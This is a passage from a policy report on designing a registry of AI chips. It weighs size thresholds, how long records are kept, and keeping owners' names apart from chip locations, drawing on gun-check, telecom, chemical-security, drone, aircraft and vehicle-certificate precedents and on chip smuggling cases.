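The simplest response to splitting is to apply the threshold to an owner's total across all sites. Suppose 120 of the 200 owners in the example registry have one small site each, and every other owner has more than 1,000 chips. An owner threshold of 1,000 chips would leave out only those 120 sites, with 42,000 chips, while a site threshold of 1,000 leaves out 400 sites with 140,000 chips. Owners could still divide their chips among shell companies, so the total would have to cover every subsidiary of the same parent. BIS already looks at the ultimate parent when it decides whether a data center's customer counts as Chinese.

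The drawback of counting by owner is that the registry must record ownership accurately, and owners' names make sites easier to identify. Counting this way would also add 280 small sites to the list, although they belong to larger companies.

#### Reports from sellers

Officials could check these totals if sellers reported their sales. A single seller cannot check them, because if a buyer got 1,000 chips from each of two sellers, neither would know that the buyer had passed a limit of 1,700. But a complete set of sales reports would itself be a registry of small owners, with quantities and dates, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

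An agency could reduce the problem by keeping a running total for each buyer and discarding the individual sales. It would notice when a buyer crossed the threshold, but without serial numbers it could not trace a stray chip to a small owner. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales larger than one H100-equivalent, and do not require formal registration of every chip. They expect few loose chips to remain once countries have listed their clusters, and rely partly on whistleblowers to report new ones.

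#### Revising the threshold

A fixed threshold becomes outdated, but people disagree about which way it should move. Commerce expected more companies to reach its thresholds as the industry grew, and suggested that later updates might limit how many had to report, which implies raising the thresholds. Scher and colleagues would be more likely to lower theirs, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a threshold of 1,000 chips would have to fall to 125 after three years to give the same protection.

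Lowering the threshold would add more small owners to the registry, and their locations are the least public. A regulator might therefore have to choose between a registry that grows more sensitive every year and one that gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the size limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the member governments on its executive council approved it.

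Owners may also cross the size threshold repeatedly. Under Commerce's proposal, a company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. A registry could use the same rule to keep an owner from dropping off the registry as soon as it sold a few chips.

### What small owners gain

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 350 chips at a small site would cost roughly $11 million. Their owner is probably a company or university, so leaving the site out of the registry protects individuals mainly by omitting its contact people. Personal privacy matters more when the listing threshold is close to a single chip.

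Physical security matters more to small owners, because their chips are valuable and easy to carry and resell. Leaving out the address, like giving only a coarse location, protects these sites most, because outsiders would struggle to find them any other way.

An exemption would also spare small owners some paperwork. Commerce estimated that its reporting rule would take respondents 5,000 hours a year in total. Even with as many as 15 companies responding, that is more than 330 hours each. A large technology company can easily handle this, but a university with one cluster might need a part-time employee for it. A registry entry could be much simpler than those reports, which also covered model training and safety tests.

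For export control, a registry could apply the threshold only to street addresses. It would record the serial number, owner, contact and country of every exported chip but require an address only from sites with at least 1,000 chips. Inspectors could still select any chip at random and ask its owner to send it in, as CNAS proposed. In the example registry, this would make the 140,000 chips at small sites eligible for inspection again without recording the addresses of those 400 sites.

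## Deleting records after a short period

Besides using regions, ranges and thresholds to limit what it collects, a registry can limit how much data accumulates by setting a retention period, the time a record stays on file before the agency deletes it. Deletion protects information about chips' past locations much better than information about their current ones. How much it hinders investigations depends on how long violations go unnoticed. Three months of history may be enough if inspectors usually discover a diversion within weeks, but if they take a year, the agency will have deleted most of the records they need.

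### Registers and ledgers

When an owner sells a chip, a register of current holdings replaces the seller's name with the buyer's, while a ledger adds a line for the sale and keeps the earlier ones. Sastry and colleagues propose a ledger. The House amendment would authorize a record of each chip's location and current end-user, which could be just a register of current holdings.

A register is enough to trace a stray chip to its last registered owner, but that may not help if the owner is a shell company. Suppose a distributor sells 350 H100s to a shell company, which registers them, then ships them to a forbidden buyer. Eight months later, an inspector asks to see one of the chips and gets no reply. The register lists only the shell company, whose office is empty. A ledger would also identify the distributor and show whether chips it sold to other customers had gone missing.

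Anyone who steals a ledger also gets the history of resales and deliveries that smugglers and competitors want. A short retention period is a compromise, because the ledger then keeps only current holdings and the most recent transfers.

### How much history accumulates

If a registry receives I records a month and keeps each one for R months, the number it eventually holds is

H = I × R.

The example registry receives 20,000 movement records a month. It would hold 60,000 records if it deleted them after three months and 1,200,000 if it deleted them after five years, so a thief who copied the whole registry would get 95 percent fewer records with the shorter period.

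Deleting records after a short period would do almost nothing to hide current locations and chip counts, because those entries stay in the registry for as long as the sites operate. It mainly hides older information, such as who supplied a company in its early years, which holders once resold chips, and whom to contact at sites that have since closed.

Backups can preserve records that the registry has deleted. If the example registry deleted records after three months but kept monthly backups for a year, the oldest backup would contain records up to 15 months old. Someone who stole all the backups would get about 300,000 records instead of 60,000. Backups can also turn a register into a rough ledger, since anyone who compares 12 monthly copies can see which entries changed.

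The FBI allowed for backups when it set the deletion schedule for its records of background checks on gun buyers. It could keep records of approved sales for up to 90 days, so it deleted them from the main system after 80 and kept 10 days of backups, according to GAO's *Gun Control* (2002). A registry could also encrypt each month's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. Every copy would then be unreadable to anyone who didn't already have the key.

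Neither method affects copies outside the agency's control. An intruder who copied the registry every three months would eventually have a complete ledger. License files, shipping declarations and archived tables of owners' names could also contain information that the registry had deleted.

### Next-day deletion of gun checks

In 2001, the US Justice Department proposed cutting the 90-day limit on keeping records of approved gun sales to less than one day, to protect the privacy of lawful buyers. GAO's report on what the FBI would lose under this change is unusually direct evidence of the drawbacks of deletion.

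It looked at the first six months of the 90-day policy, from July 2001 to January 2002, when the FBI processed about 2.6 million checks. In 235 cases, the FBI approved a sale, later learned that the law barred the buyer from having a gun, and began trying to get the gun back. The FBI used the stored record to find the dealer, confirmed that the buyer had taken the gun, and alerted the local police and ATF, the federal firearms agency. In 228 of these cases, or 97 percent, the FBI could not have done this under next-day deletion, because the new information arrived after the record would have been deleted.

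| Time from approval to reversal | Retrievals | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 7 | 3% |
| 1–20 days | 83 | 38% |
| 21–40 days | 52 | 60% |
| 41–60 days | 50 | 82% |
| 61–80 days | 43 | 100% |

The average delay was 34 days, but the true average must have been longer, because the FBI could not reverse an approval after deleting the record. It reversed 142 of these approvals within 40 days and another 93 in the next 40. If the number had kept falling by about a third every 40 days, roughly 180 more mistakes would have been found after day 80. The FBI may therefore have missed a large share of the cases under the 90-day policy too.

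Next-day deletion would have prevented little of the work that the FBI could schedule. Officials said that with ten more staff, they could keep all their routine audits by doing them hourly or daily instead of monthly or quarterly. But they could not control when a court or police department would send new information about a buyer. A compute registry could likewise check each filing for errors on the day it arrived, but a tip about an old sale might come after the filing had been deleted.

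As a compromise, the Justice Department suggested that the FBI delete the buyer's name but keep the dealer's identification number and the transaction's number and date for 90 days. Investigators could then get the name from the dealer, who had to keep sales records for at least 20 years. GAO replied that this might not help in about half of the 228 cases, because the FBI had found those mistakes while looking into another purchase by the same person and needed the name to find the earlier purchase.

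A registry that kept a chip's serial number and seller but deleted the buyer would have the same weakness. It would help an officer who had found a stray chip, but not one who had received a tip about a suspicious company.

Congress nevertheless required faster deletion in a 2004 law, which gave the FBI 24 hours to destroy records of approved purchases. The law made prohibited buyers harder to identify, according to a later update to a separate GAO report, also titled *Gun Control*.

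### Telephone records in Germany

Evidence from Germany seems to suggest the opposite. A 2007 law required telecommunications companies to store traffic data, such as who called whom and from where, for several months in case investigators needed it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in March 2010. *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Federal Office of Justice, examined whether the police had become worse at solving crimes.

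The researchers found no sign of it in the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. The study's conclusions, in an English version from the Max Planck Institute (2022), cover the years 1987 to 2010. None of the types of crime examined had a noticeably different clearance rate in 2008, when stored data was generally available. The Swiss police also did not solve systematically more crimes than the German police, although Swiss companies had stored traffic data for about ten years.

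This method could easily have missed real losses. In *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, a summary for a parliamentary hearing, Albrecht (2012) acknowledged that a direct test was impossible and that only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. The police handle so many cases without phone data that losing that data could ruin some investigations but barely change the overall clearance rate.

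Investigators told the researchers that this was happening, especially with crimes that victims often report late, such as online fraud. Some responded by requesting data sooner and more often, before they had narrowed down their suspects. Others sometimes intercepted the content of calls instead. A short retention period meant to protect privacy can therefore lead to more intrusive investigations.

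In a newer study, Wolfgang Maennig and a co-author compared crime in 11 EU countries that had required data retention at least temporarily. Property crime fell by 7 to 8 percent within two years, according to the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), although clearance rates rose only slightly. Maennig attributes most of the fall to deterrence, which clearance rates don't measure, and warns that it may fade as offenders adapt. The study found no significant effect on violent crime.

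GAO and the Max Planck researchers can both be right because they measured different things. GAO counted cases in which the FBI needed a particular record, while the Max Planck researchers looked at national rates for whole categories of crime. Their method would not have detected the loss of all 228 gun retrievals, because those retrievals involved only about one check in 11,000.

Chip smuggling is more like the gun cases. A transfer record may be the only link between a missing chip and the company that sold it, and one case can involve thousands of chips. An average over all owners would be a poor measure of the harm from losing such a record.

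Smugglers could also plan around a known retention period. Some of the German investigators thought technically skilled offenders could exploit differences in how long phone companies kept data. If a registry deleted transfer records after three months, a shell company could leave its chips in place for four months before shipping them, and the record of who had sold them would be gone before anyone noticed.

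### The breach of a lapsed chemical program

The US government kept data on the chemical industry after the program that needed it had ended. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required companies to report their holdings of certain dangerous chemicals above set amounts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, later ran the program. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), the program covered about 3,200 high-risk sites and was checking about 500,000 people for links to terrorism when its legal authority expired in July 2023.

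The data was still online in January 2024, about six months after the authority expired, when an intruder broke into a device that provided remote access to the system and installed software for running commands on it. CISA (2024) warned companies that the intruder might have reached information they had submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. That information included the chemicals at each site and how the site stored them, assessments of its weak points, its security plans, and personal details of staff and visitors.

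CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that anyone had stolen it. But it could not rule out theft with high confidence because the old system gave it limited visibility, according to a notice to Congress that Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached to a letter. According to the notice, copies of the encryption keys were in the same environment, although CISA believed the intruder could not have seen them.

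Deleting old entries after a short period might not have protected many people. According to the notice, the data covered 506,191 people, close to the number under vetting when the program ended, so most entries were probably still current as far as CISA knew. Some may still have been out of date, because a 2014 law required companies to submit a person's details only once, as the Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Personnel Surety Program* (2015) explains. A compute registry would have the same problem if owners had to register chips but not report changes.

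Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2007), the government could keep chemical surveys and vulnerability assessments of the sites themselves for ten years after a site was no longer active. A rule to delete everything 90 days after the program's authority expired would have been more effective, since it would have emptied the system by the end of October 2023. But companies would have had to resubmit everything if Congress had revived the program.

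CISA kept the program's old data, but no longer had it in a readily accessible form when GAO asked to review it for its 2026 report.

Data minimization made the response to the breach harder in one respect. CISA had no authority to collect addresses or contact details for the people it vetted, so it could not warn them directly. It asked the companies to notify them but could not require the companies to do so.

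US rules on AI have been short-lived too. The executive order behind the Commerce Department's survey of AI developers lasted about 15 months. A law creating a compute registry could set a deadline for deleting the data, or moving it to an offline archive, if the law expired.

### How long smuggling cases take

Two recent prosecutions suggest how far back investigators might need to look. Alan Hao Hsu and a Texas company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department. They pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025. Prosecutors also accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of exporting Nvidia chips to China from October 2022 to July 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips*. Those charges became public in August 2025.

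The table shows how much of each export period a registry's records would still have covered on the date of the charges or plea, if nobody had told it to keep them longer.

| Case | Exports | Charges or plea | Covered with 3 months' retention | Covered with 12 months' retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang | October 2022–July 2025 | August 2025 | 3 of 34 months | 12 of 34 months |
| Hsu and Hao Global | October 2024–May 2025 | October 2025 | None of 8 months | Nearly all of 8 months |

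Keeping records for five years would have covered both cases completely. But two cases are a tiny sample, and their dates could make the necessary retention period look too long or too short. Investigators know about smuggling before they file charges and can copy the records they need, so the delay before discovery is shorter than these dates suggest. But court cases include only the smugglers who get caught, and some exports from the same years may not come to light until much later.

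One case can also lead to others. After Hsu's plea, prosecutors charged two more men, Gong and Yuan, in the same investigation, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that in another case, prosecutors say the chips went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. Tracing a route like that could require several transfer records, and a registry with a short retention period would delete the earliest one, which names the original seller, first.

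Investigators would have other evidence besides registry records. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a 2026 case in which border officers at Newark airport detained a suspect's phone, which contained messages about sending chips to China through Thailand. Messages like these may prove intent better than a registry could, but investigators first need a reason to look at the phone.

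Exporters' own files could fill in some of the missing history. US export rules have long required companies to keep transaction records for five years, and prosecutors have generally had five years from an offense to bring charges. If the registry deleted records of transfers after one year, prosecutors would depend on company files for the other four. That could work well if a customer deceived an honest exporter, but it would work poorly if the exporter is the suspect or a shell company that no longer exists.

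### Choosing a retention period

An invented model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose that inspectors take 12 months on average to discover a violation, and that their chance of discovering it in the next month is always the same, however long it has gone unnoticed. The delays then follow an exponential distribution. If the registry keeps records for R months, the share of needed records that still exist at the time of discovery is

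P = 1 − e^(−R/12).

| Retention period | Movement records in the example registry | Needed records that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60,000 | 22% |
| 12 months | 240,000 | 63% |
| 24 months | 480,000 | 86% |
| 36 months | 720,000 | 95% |
| 60 months | 1,200,000 | 99% |

Each additional year of retention adds 240,000 records that a thief could steal, while the benefit to inspectors shrinks. The second year preserves another 23 percent of the records inspectors need, but the fifth preserves only about 1 percent. On these assumptions, two or three years would be a sensible compromise. The answer would change if smugglers deliberately waited for records to expire, because their delays would not follow the assumed pattern.

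More frequent inspections would allow a shorter retention period. If inspectors check 250 random serial numbers a month, they have about an even chance of noticing within three months that 1,000 of the example registry's chips are missing. At 500 checks a month, the chance rises to 78 percent.

Small losses take much longer to find. If only 100 chips are missing, 250 checks a month have a 26 percent chance of finding one within a year. An agency that wants to detect losses of that size would need to keep records for several years or pay for many more inspections.

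### Legal holds

A legal hold is an order to keep particular records past their normal deletion date because investigators may need them. The FBI's gun-check rules had a similar exception that let the bureau keep records of approved sales as long as it needed them to pursue identified misuse.

With holds, the retention period only has to last until someone becomes suspicious, not until the case ends. Suppose each investigation in the model takes another 12 months after discovery. If the registry kept records for 24 months and had no holds, the needed records would last through the investigation in 63 percent of cases. A hold on the day of discovery would raise that to 86 percent. With a 12-month retention period, a hold would make a larger difference, raising the share from zero to 63 percent.

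A hold cannot restore a record the registry has already deleted. The German researchers asked investigators, prosecutors and judges about a similar measure called "quick freeze", which stops phone companies from deleting existing data. The interviewees agreed that it was no substitute for routine storage, because they often needed data from before anyone suspected a crime.

Holds need not expose much more data. The example registry receives an average of 100 movement records a month for each of its 200 owners. If it normally deleted records after three months, then after two years, holds on ten average owners would add about 24,000 records to the 60,000 it would have anyway.

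However, a list of holds would be valuable to a smuggler because it shows whom the authorities suspect. Copying the relevant records into the investigators' own files would be safer than marking them in the registry, where a thief could read the marks. An agency could also abuse holds by putting one on every owner, which would turn a three-month limit into permanent storage. To prevent that, the law could require each hold to name a specific case and expire unless a judge renews it.

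### Deletion when a chip is retired

A registry could keep a chip's whole history until the chip goes out of use, rather than starting the retention period at each transfer. The chemical program's schedule was similar, since the ten years for site data started only when a facility was no longer active. Every working chip would then have a complete record from its first sale to its current owner, no matter how long inspectors took to discover a problem.

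This might require less storage than a fixed five-year period. If every chip in the example registry worked for exactly five years and its transfers were spread evenly over its life, the registry would keep the average record for two and a half years and hold about 600,000 records. But many transfers probably happen early in a chip's life, when it passes from maker to distributor to buyer, so the total would be higher.

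Owners could exploit this policy by reporting smuggled chips as broken, which would explain the chips' absence and erase the evidence of where they came from. The lie could be hard to spot if a smuggler spread the false reports across many sites. If chips in the example registry failed as often as those at the American supercomputing center, owners would retire about 4,500 broken chips a year. But a small site with 350 chips would lose only one or two a year, so a report that all of them had failed would stand out.

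Before the registry deleted any records, inspectors could ask owners to hand in their retired chips or at least show them. The registry could also wait a year after retirement and then keep only the chips' serial numbers. A thief would learn little from that list, but an officer who found one of the chips running in Shenzhen would know that its retirement report was false. The list would not identify the owner who filed the report. The manufacturer might still have a record of the first buyer, but that is not necessarily the same owner.

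Some owners will go out of business without reporting their chips as retired. The registry would need a maximum retention period for those chips, or it would keep their records indefinitely.

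## Keeping owners' identities apart from chip locations

Even a registry that keeps every field and deletes nothing can make a breach less harmful by storing owners' names in one file and the locations of their chips in another. A thief who gets only one file has names or addresses but not both. This protects tenants in shared buildings well but does little for the biggest data centers, whose owners are usually public knowledge. Inspectors can still find out who owns a site, though it may take longer, and they may not notice that a dozen sites belong to one company.

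### Two tables and a request

An agency can keep owners' identities apart from chip locations by giving each site a random code, such as 7K3Q, and entering it in two tables. The site table holds the code, address, chip type and count. The linking table, kept by a separate office, holds the code, the owner's name and the contacts. An inspector who wants to know who owns site 7K3Q sends that office the code and a legal reason for asking. The office checks the reason, sends back only the owner's name and logs the request.

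The code that stands for each owner must be random. If it were a hash of the owner's name, a thief could recover the name by hashing guesses until one matched, as with an address hashed without an added random number. The linking table and the site table must also be on separate computers. Keeping them together would be a mistake like that of the US chemical security program, which kept copies of its encryption keys in the same environment as its data.

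Serial numbers pose a privacy risk in either table. In the site table, they would let a thief who also had the manufacturer's sales records work out who owned each site. In the linking table, they would show how many chips each owner had. For export control, the linking table is probably the better place, because the mail-in inspections that CNAS proposed require a chip's serial number, owner and contact but not its address. Inspectors could then run the whole program without joining the two tables.

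Without serial numbers, the linking table for the example registry would have only 500 lines. An agency could easily keep a file that small on a computer with no network connection. But a corrupt employee could photograph all of it in a few minutes.

### Pseudonyms in European law

Privacy lawyers call this technique pseudonymization. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, defines it as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the organization keeps separately and protects. Anonymization goes further, because nobody, including the organization that collected the data, can reasonably reconnect them with the person. A compute registry can't anonymize its records, because inspectors couldn't question or fine an owner they couldn't identify.

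In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* for public consultation. Under the guidelines, organizations should replace or delete identifiers and store the linking information separately, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Coded data are still personal data under the guidelines if the organization or someone else can link them to an individual.

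The EU's highest court took a more flexible view that September in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB collected their comments, replaced their names with random codes that only it could reverse, and passed some of the comments to an outside firm.

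According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the court held that whether such comments are personal data depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people who wrote them. The case arose under a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines the key terms identically.

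Under the ruling, the same table can be personal data for one organization and not for another. An agency that held both tables could identify everyone in them, while a contractor who received only the site table might be unable to identify anyone. The court's question is also worth asking about thieves, who might be able to work out whose chips these are from everything else they know.

Like the rest of European privacy law, these rules would cover little in a compute registry beyond records about contact people and the occasional individual who owns chips. The US Privacy Act also covers only records about individuals. A government that wanted to keep company names apart from chip locations would have to require that in the law creating the registry.

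### Testing the design on three entries

Separating owners' identities from chip locations is less useful when a thief can easily guess the missing half of an entry. The table compares three invented entries in a registry that records street addresses and keeps serial numbers elsewhere.

| Entry | Thief has the site table | Thief has the linking table | Thief has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large campus with 50,000 chips | Address and count, plus the owner's name from press reports | The company owns chips, which everyone knew | Address, count, owner and contacts |
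| Tenant with 350 chips in a shared data center | Address and count, but not which tenant | The company owns chips, but not where or how many | Address, count, owner and contacts |
| University cluster with 350 chips | Address and count, plus the university's name from the address | The university owns chips, probably on its campus, but not how many | Address, count, owner and contacts |

Storing owners' identities separately from chip locations barely helps a large campus, because news reports and satellite images have already connected the address with its owner. It helps a university only slightly more, since anyone who knows its name or address can find the other. Only a tenant in a shared building gets real protection. If 30 companies rent space there, a thief with the site table doesn't know which of them has the chips, but could rule out unlikely ones, such as a local bank, and might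 be left with three or four plausible names.

Recording regions instead of addresses would extend the protection to the university. In the example region, its entry would be one of 20 unnamed entries for small sites. The large campus would still stand out by its chip count. A thief with both tables would also find the university at once, because its name would be enough to look up its address.

### Looking up the owner of a drone

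American drone rules already keep owners' identities apart from drone locations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally requires drones to use Remote ID, a radio signal that gives an identification number and a position. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, but the FAA keeps the owners' names in a database that is mostly closed to the public.

GAO's *Drones* (2024) describes how police got from a drone's number to its owner's name. They had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also helped with other cases, including drug smuggling, and typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said this would significantly delay their response. Seven is a small sample, but the complaint is easy to believe, since most small drones can't fly for even an hour.

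The delay had other causes besides separate storage. Until September 2023, under its privacy notice, the FAA could share owners' details with police only when they were relevant to an FAA enforcement matter. The FAA also had no electronic system that police could use to look up owners. It published the Remote ID rule in January 2021, and five years later it showed GAO that it had built an interface through which authorized users could retrieve registrations. The Department of Homeland Security has an agreement to use the interface. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part and has no direct access.

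A two-day delay would matter less for most chip investigations. If inspectors take a year on average to discover a violation, two more days add about half a percent to that time. Shipments in progress are the exception, because a customs officer with a crate of servers at an airport needs to know within hours whether the sender is the registered owner. A compute registry should therefore have an electronic lookup from the start, along with a law that says which agencies may use it.

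Faster access also weakens the separation. During GAO's review, the FAA was opening the drone database to about 6,000 inspectors and technicians. A thief could bribe or impersonate any of them, and even this change would not have given police the names in real time.

### Temporary codes for aircraft

Most aircraft broadcast a code with their position. Volunteers around the world pick up the signals with cheap receivers, and websites turn them into live maps. In the United States, anyone can convert the code into a registration number and look it up in a public registry, although since 2025 owners have been able to ask the FAA to withhold their details, according to Fortune (2025).

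In January 2020 the FAA began offering private operators temporary codes that only the FAA and the operator should be able to link to the aircraft. The FAA's *ADS-B Privacy* explains that an operator can request a new code every 20 days but must use the permanent one outside U.S.-managed airspace. The FAA can still identify the aircraft for air traffic control, the military or the police, so the system weakens enforcement very little.

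Temporary aircraft codes gave their early users very little privacy. Michel and Strohmeier, in *Flying in Private Mode*, found 16 aircraft using them between January and May 2020 and worked out the true registration of every one. The codes came from a recognizable block, so the aircraft were easy to spot. Some had kept their old call signs, which identified them immediately. For the others, the researchers noted where an aircraft first took off under its new code, then looked for one that had landed there under a permanent code and had not taken off again under that code. If several aircraft fitted, they compared the places each one usually flew to.

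None of the 16 changed its temporary code during those months, so the researchers used a simulation to estimate how well repeated changes would work. The simulated aircraft flew at random among 100 airports and changed codes every 28 days. The table gives the share of the fleet that a tracker could still follow after 150 days.

| Aircraft using temporary codes | Still traceable after 150 days |
|---|---|
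| 50 | 87.9% |
| 100 | 57.8% |
| 200 | 15.3% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

An aircraft that changes its code when it is the only participant at an airport gains nothing, because the unfamiliar code that takes off must belong to the aircraft that landed. This happens less often when more aircraft participate. Recognizing aircraft types also helps a tracker. In a fleet of 200, a tracker who could distinguish seven types could follow 50.3 percent of the aircraft after 200 days, compared with 7.7 percent for one who could not distinguish types. Real aircraft would be easier to follow than these figures suggest, since many fly the same few routes.

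Elon Musk, for example, requested temporary codes for his jet four times in 2022 and used the last one for a single flight before going back to the permanent code, according to flight data cited by Business Insider. Jack Sweeney, the student who was publishing the jet's movements, had continued to follow it. The FAA had issued only about 300 temporary codes by then. It still runs the program and, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Comments on Renewing Plane Privacy Address Paperwork* (2026), is allowing for up to 15,000 respondents.

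A code in a compute registry could fail for the same reason. Changing the code of the only 50,000-chip site in a region would not hide the site, just as it would not hide a lone aircraft at a small airport. A batch of 350 chips that left one region under one code and reached another under a different code would be easy to match if no other batch of that size moved that week.

### Five organizations and one bad car

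Engineers have designed a more elaborate system for cars that warn each other of danger by radio. Each car would broadcast its position and speed up to ten times a second and sign the messages with a digital certificate, so that other cars could trust them. Anyone with enough roadside receivers could follow a car that used a single permanent certificate. The design in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) would therefore give each car at least 20 certificates a week and have it switch among them, perhaps every five minutes.

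Someone must still be able to stop a car from sending false warnings. The design divides the information needed to do this among separate organizations, so that no single one can track a car.

| Organization | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Registration authority | Which car asked for certificates | The contents of the certificates |
| Certificate authority | The contents of the certificates | Which car received them |
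| Two linkage authorities | Half each of the values that tie a car's certificates together | The other half |
| Misbehavior authority | Reports of false warnings | Which car sent them |

Suppose several cars report false warnings signed with two different certificates. The misbehavior authority asks the certificate authority for the encrypted linking values, then asks one of the linkage authorities whether both certificates belong to the same car. The linkage authority can answer yes or no. If the evidence is good enough, the certificate authority supplies a fingerprint of the car's original request, and the registration authority uses it to find the car and refuse it any more certificates. Finally, the two linkage authorities release values that let other cars recognize and ignore the certificates it still has.

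The misbehavior authority never learns the car's permanent credential, so it can shut out a car without knowing whose it is. A compute registry could similarly block new chip sales to the owner of a suspicious site before anyone outside the linking office knew the owner's name.

Even the order of records can undo this kind of separation. The registration authority shuffles requests before forwarding them, because the certificate authority could otherwise guess from their order which ones came from the same car. In a compute registry, a thief with both a site table and a list of owners could match them without any codes if both were in order of registration.

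Brecht and colleagues also recommend that the organizations demand proof of authority for each request, limit how many they answer, and keep logs for regular audits. Their paper describes a design but does not measure how quickly or accurately it catches bad cars, and they were still working on the methods for detecting false warnings. Several commercial providers now issue certificates for real vehicles, according to USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet*. But in July 2025 the industry group 5GAA reported in *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* that the United States and Canada had no common policy for running these systems, and that the few providers with their own policies had not completed them. Written rules are essential because the organizations could defeat the design by sharing their files.

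### Adding up one owner's sites

Regulators who look only at the site table can easily miss a large owner. The firm described earlier, which owns 12 small sites with 4,200 chips in total, would appear as 12 unrelated entries of 350 chips each. Nobody could enforce a legal limit on each owner's total without the linking table.

One possible solution is to give only yes-or-no answers, as the vehicle system does. A regulator who suspected that two sites had the same owner could ask the linking office to confirm it without learning the owner's name. This works for checking a few suspicions but not for searching the whole registry. With 500 sites there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs, and a regulator who asked about all of them would know exactly which sites shared an owner. Limiting the number of questions is therefore as important as keeping the answers short.

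Having the linking office add up each owner's chips would be more efficient. Every month it would receive the codes and chip counts, but not the addresses, and report any owner whose total exceeded the limit. But the office would then have each owner's name and total, which is most of what a competitor wants to know.

Neither method helps if the linking table lists 12 shell companies instead of the firm behind them. An agency would have to find out who ultimately controls each company. This has become harder in the United States because, as *Treasury Ends Reporting Requirement For U.S. Aircraft LLCs* (Ryan, 2026) describes, a final Treasury Department rule ended the requirement for domestic companies to report their real owners to the department. A registry that applied limits to owners would probably have to collect this information itself.

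### Errors in matching

Codes also make mistakes harder to notice. A clerk who saw a Japanese university's name beside an address in Texas might suspect an error, but the code 7K3Q beside the same address would not look wrong. If one in 1,000 of the example registry's 20,000 monthly movement records had the wrong code, 240 records a year would point to the wrong owner or to nobody. Investigators could then pursue an honest company instead of the real owner.

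Credit card numbers include a check digit, calculated from the other digits, so that typing errors can be detected. A registry could add a check character to its codes and catch nearly all errors in a single character. This would not help when the code was right but the linking table was out of date. If a company sold a site in March and the linking office recorded the sale in April, a request made in between would return the old owner's name. The office should therefore date every change and keep the previous entry for as long as investigators might need it.

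Registries should also avoid reusing codes. The FAA warns that it may give an aircraft's temporary code to another aircraft later, so anyone who looks up an old flight has to know which aircraft had the code that day. The FAA has a limited range of numbers, but a compute registry could make its codes long enough never to run out.

### Stable codes and changing codes

In the design described so far, each site has its own code. An agency could instead give each owner one permanent code and record it with each of that owner's sites and transfers. Regulators could then add up the firm's 12 sites and track their growth from year to year without opening the linking table.

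A thief could do the same, and would need to identify only one site to identify them all. Suppose that each of the 12 sites has a 10 percent chance of being recognizable from a news report or some other public source. The chance that at least one of them is recognizable is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

The thief could therefore identify the owner of about 8.6 of the 12 sites on average if the firm had a permanent owner code, compared with 1.2 if it had a separate code for each site. A permanent code would also reveal the firm's past deliveries, since they would all carry it.

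Changing the codes every month would prevent a thief from building up such a profile, but only if nothing else in the entries stayed the same. A data center's address doesn't change, so someone with the June and July copies of the site table could match the entries by address. Recording only the region would not be enough, because a site with exactly 347 chips in both months would still be easy to recognize. Changing the codes would begin to work if the registry recorded a region instead of an address and a range instead of an exact chip count. The example region's 20 small sites would then look alike, and nobody could match June's entries to July's.

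Regulators who relied on the site table would have the same difficulty. They would have to ask the linking office to connect the months before they could see that a site had grown from 150 chips to 900 over a year, or that one site had emptied while another filled up. The linking table would also grow from 500 lines to 6,000 a year.

Letting an owner hold several codes at once would make fraud possible. In the vehicle system, a hacker who took over one car could use its 20 certificates to pose as 20 cars reporting the same false hazard. *SECMACE* (2017), another design for vehicle certificates, describes the usual remedy of issuing certificates whose validity periods don't overlap. An owner with several valid codes could similarly pose as several small owners and stay below a listing threshold. The linking office could prevent this by issuing all the codes itself and checking each owner's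 total before approving a new one.

A compute registry should not copy one feature of the vehicle system. When the authorities shut out a car, the values they release expose its future certificates but not its earlier ones, so nobody can reconstruct where the car had been. Chip investigators usually need the earlier records, because the sales that matter have already happened by the time they suspect a company.

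An agency could combine the two kinds of code by giving each site one code for as long as it operated, since changing it would hide so little, and giving every transfer a new code. Someone who stole the transfer records could not sort them by company unless the quantities or serial numbers showed which transfers were connected. The linking office could still assemble a company's whole history for an investigator with a good reason to ask.

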